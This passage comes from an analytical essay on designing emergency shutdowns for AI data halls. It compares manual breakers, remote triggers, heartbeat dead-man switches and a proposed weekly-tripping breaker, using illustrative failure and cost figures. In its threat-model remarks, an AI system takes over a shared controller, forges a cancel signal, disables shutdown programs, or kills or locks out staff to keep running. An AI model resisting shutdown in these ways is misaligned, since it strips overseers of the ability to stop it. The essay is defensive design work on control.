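The table compares four ways of stopping the thinly staffed hall, using illustrative figures. The 1.7 per cent for the shared controller includes the coil and power supply that the new button needs.

| Design | Failure on demand | False shutdowns a year | Time from decision to stop | Exposure to attack | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle only | 5.1% | 0.01 | Up to ten minutes' walk | An attacker has to enter the building | Breaker tests and somebody nearby |
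| Handle and independent remote trigger | 0.2% | 0.11 | Under a minute | A stolen login can stop the hall but can't disable the handle | Also the network, logins, coil and coil supply |
| Button and remote trigger through one controller | 1.7% | At least 0.11 | Under a minute by remote command | Taking over the controller blocks both | As above, plus the controller and its software |
| Handle, with an automatic stop on loss of a heartbeat | 0.12% | About 6 | Under a minute, plus the silence the receiver tolerates | Cutting the link stops the hall, and a stolen key can keep it running | Urgent repair of every fault in the link |

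If staff take minutes to decide to stop an AI system, a faster breaker would hardly shorten the total time. Automation World's *Siemens and Infineon Collaborate to Develop Semiconductor Technology* reports Siemens's claim that its semiconductor breakers interrupt a current within microseconds, up to 1,000 times faster than conventional ones. That speed helps with a short circuit, but it would save only a fraction of a second in this case.

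Duplicating the shared controller would not easily fix the problem. Downer points out that redundant parts often need another part to manage them, and that duplicating this manager would create the need for yet another. According to a 1993 report to the Federal Aviation Administration, some of these parts "just have to work correctly". The handle and the independent remote trigger need no manager, because each can open the breaker whatever state the other is in. Owners who want a single log of emergency stops can connect both paths to a recorder that cannot interrupt them.

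The heartbeat design relies on a broken sender falling silent, but equipment doesn't always fail the way its designers expect. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer. It had a backup, but according to Downer, the designers had assumed that a failed unit would produce zero volts, and this one produced a high voltage. Similarly, a heartbeat sender stuck repeating its last message would keep the hall running after an operator had tried to stop it. Numbering the messages would let the receiver reject repeats.

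### Three sites

The best design depends on the site. The next table compares the four designs for a laboratory with trained staff beside the breaker day and night, a data hall that nobody can reach in time, and a service that runs in 100 thinly staffed halls. For the service, the table gives the chance that at least one hall keeps running, assuming that shutdown failures in different halls are independent.

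| Design | Staffed laboratory | Unstaffed data hall | Service in 100 halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle only | 0.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Handle and independent remote trigger | 0.11% | 2.1% | 18% |
| Button and remote trigger through one controller | 1.6% | 3.1% | 82% |
| Handle, with a stop on loss of a heartbeat | 0.10% | 0.5% | 11% |

**The laboratory.** The choice depends on staffing. If somebody is always beside the breaker and an emergency happens every ten years, the remote trigger is worth its false shutdowns only if a missed stop does about 200 times as much harm as a false one. Many owners could reasonably keep just the handle. But if staff are present for only 50 of the week's 168 hours and leave the AI system running when they go home, the handle alone would fail in about 70 per cent of emergencies. Adding a remote trigger would reduce this to 1.5 per cent. The laboratory could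 instead shut the system down whenever the last person leaves, if it can do without 118 hours of computing a week.

In an unstaffed hall, a manual handle is useless if the harm takes 20 minutes and the nearest technician is an hour away, so the owners need at least a remote trigger. Whether they should also have the hall shut down automatically when the heartbeat stops depends on how long the harm takes. At 20 minutes, the break-even ratio for automatic shutdown is about 3,700, as in the hall without a handle. If the harm takes four hours and a technician reaches the handle in time in nine emergencies out of ten, the ratio rises to about 37,000. Most owners would then do better to treat the lost heartbeat as an alarm and send the technician.

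If the harm takes only seconds, none of the four designs is enough. A remote operator is too slow, and a heartbeat can detect a broken link but not a dangerous AI system. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that keeping a person in the loop is critical but impractical. One alternative is to prove that a system will stay within safe limits, but this is possible only when people fully understand how it behaves. Manheim's simpler alternative is an automatic circuit breaker. The hall would need a circuit breaker with a sensor that can recognise the danger.

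For the service in 100 halls, the cost of a false stop matters most. IBTimes UK's *'Over-Revving the Engine'* puts the cost of downtime at AI facilities at several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. Suppose the whole service would lose $200,000 a minute, or $2,000 for each hall. A half-hour false stop in one hall would then cost $60,000 if no other hall can take over the work, and perhaps $10,000 if the others take over most of it.

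| Addition to the service | False stops a year across all halls | Worth having if a missed stop costs more than (others take over) | Worth having if a missed stop costs more than (no spare capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote triggers, added to the handles | 10 | $1.2 million | $7 million |
| Stop on loss of a heartbeat, instead of a remote trigger | About 580 more | About $900 million | About $5 billion |

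A missed stop here means at least one hall keeps running, and the calculation again uses an assumed rate of one emergency every ten years. Remote triggers are easy to justify at either price, but the heartbeat is much harder to justify, especially without spare capacity.

The consequences of a shutdown also affect whether anybody will order one. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything in it, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He thinks the people responsible for a kill switch are very unlikely to use it unless they would be liable for the damage caused by not using it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who depend on a system have a reason to resist its removal. If the service's operator doesn't give the command in half of all emergencies, every design that waits for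 that command will fail in at least half of them.

### A breaker that trips once a week

The case for a simple manual control is clearest in a recent proposal to install one at sites worldwide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course, has called for an "off switch". *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests making it a literal circuit breaker. Every large data centre, internet provider, mobile carrier and major traffic node would have a mechanical breaker, not connected to the internet, on its power supply. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would trip unless an operator at its site had acted within the previous three hours to keep the power on.

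The breakers rely on a slow heartbeat signal that a person has to supply by hand, so they cut the power without anybody deciding to use them. If an AI system had killed the staff or locked them out, its computers would lose power within about a week. An attacker on the network couldn't forge the operator's action, there would be no secret key to steal, and an inspector could check the equipment by looking at it. Rosenfeld also hopes that AI systems would learn about the breakers and hesitate to eliminate the people who keep the power on. The breakers would have to sit downstream of any backup power.

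The proposal gives up speed. If an emergency began at a random time, the next weekly trip would come three and a half days later on average. A weekly trip would have had a one in eight chance of falling in the 21 hours between the first theft from Hugging Face and the moment when many of the agents stopped. Even then, the operators would have kept the power on, because they didn't know about the attack. If the breaker also had a handle, staff on site could stop the computers at once.

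It is also unselective, because a breaker on an internet provider's power supply cuts off hospitals and shops along with the AI system. Operators who were ill, late or confused about the time would cause false shutdowns. If each operator forgot once in 1,000 weeks, a given site would lose power only about once in 19 years, but with 100,000 sites, about 100 would lose power every week, all at the same instant.

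In Perrow's terms, the design makes each site less complex but couples the sites more tightly, because they all run on the same clock. Rosenfeld could loosen that coupling by giving each region a different hour, so that a widespread mistake with the reset would not take every site's load off the grid at the same time.

The proposal protects better against an AI system that has overcome people than against people who keep pressing the button. To stop a system that runs at 100 sites, all 100 operators would have to let their breakers trip. If each were 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that at least one kept the power on would be 99.4 per cent. After years of weekly resets without an emergency, some of Norman's dedicated workers would probably build a device to press the button for them. If staff always reset the breaker before it opened, a stuck one would go unnoticed unless the rules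 required each site to let it trip occasionally.

Rosenfeld would start with software switches protected by cryptography while engineers built the hardware. That would be quicker, but these early switches would lack the isolation that makes the mechanical version attractive. He presents the system as an emergency backstop alongside other safeguards, which seems right.

### Abrupt and orderly shutdown

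Opening a breaker shuts the servers down without warning, and how much that matters depends on what they were running. For example, if a training run on 10,000 chips saves its progress every three hours and each chip costs $2 an hour, an abrupt stop loses an average of an hour and a half of work, worth $30,000.

An emergency stop may also damage equipment. IBTimes UK reports that AI training already makes power demand swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, and that these swings wear out cooling and backup systems early. One stop would add only one more swing, so the extra wear is probably small, but stopping many sites at once could disturb the grid.

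An abrupt stop can do far more harm to the services that depend on a system than to the data hall itself. A hospital or a fleet of vehicles, for example, may need time to switch to a backup. An abrupt stop can also destroy evidence, because a server's working memory is erased when the power fails. An agent's latest instructions and the passwords it was using may exist only in that memory, and staff may need them to find other copies of the agent. Continuously copying logs to separate storage preserves some of this evidence however the system stops.

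An orderly shutdown gives servers time to save their work and hand over their tasks. Dalvenjah FoxFire (2001), in *Re: Operate until failure*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, proposed an "Emergency Graceful Shutdown" button beside the ordinary power-off button. It would send a signal by wire to a relay on each machine, where a program would detect the signal and shut the machine down properly. The signal could be a coded series of pulses, so that electrical noise or a loose connection wouldn't trigger a shutdown, and a second signal could cancel the shutdown.

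The orderly stage needs a hard power cut as a backup because an AI system may have taken over the machines that run the listening programs. A staged stop could begin by cutting the system's outside connections, except the link for the stop command. The machines would then save their work and memory, and a separate timer would open the breaker after a fixed delay, though each added part can fail.

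| Added part | How it might fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal wire and relays | Some machines never receive the warning | They lose unsaved work when the breaker opens |
| Listening program | It crashes, or the AI system disables it | The same |
| Timer | It never sends the final command | The hall keeps running unless somebody pulls the handle |
| Timer | It acts too early | The stop is abrupt after all |
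| Cancel signal | An attacker or the AI system forges it | The hall keeps running unless somebody pulls the handle |

If each of 1,000 machines has a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing the warning signal, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one misses it. This matters little, because the power cut stops that machine anyway. The timer matters more. If it fails twice in 1,000 demands and controls only the remote path, the thinly staffed hall's chance of failing on demand rises from 0.2 to 0.21 per cent. If the owners also route the handle through the timer, it rises to 0.4 per cent.

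The delay gives a dangerous system more time to act. In the training example, a five-minute delay that saves $30,000 of work is worthwhile only if the AI system is likely to do less than $6,000 of harm a minute. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so even a two-minute orderly stop would have cost it about $20 million. For an AI system steering vehicles, an abrupt stop may be more dangerous than an orderly one.

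An operator often won't know which kind of emergency it is. FoxFire leaves the ordinary power-off button next to the new one, so an operator who starts an orderly shutdown can still cut the power immediately if it goes wrong.
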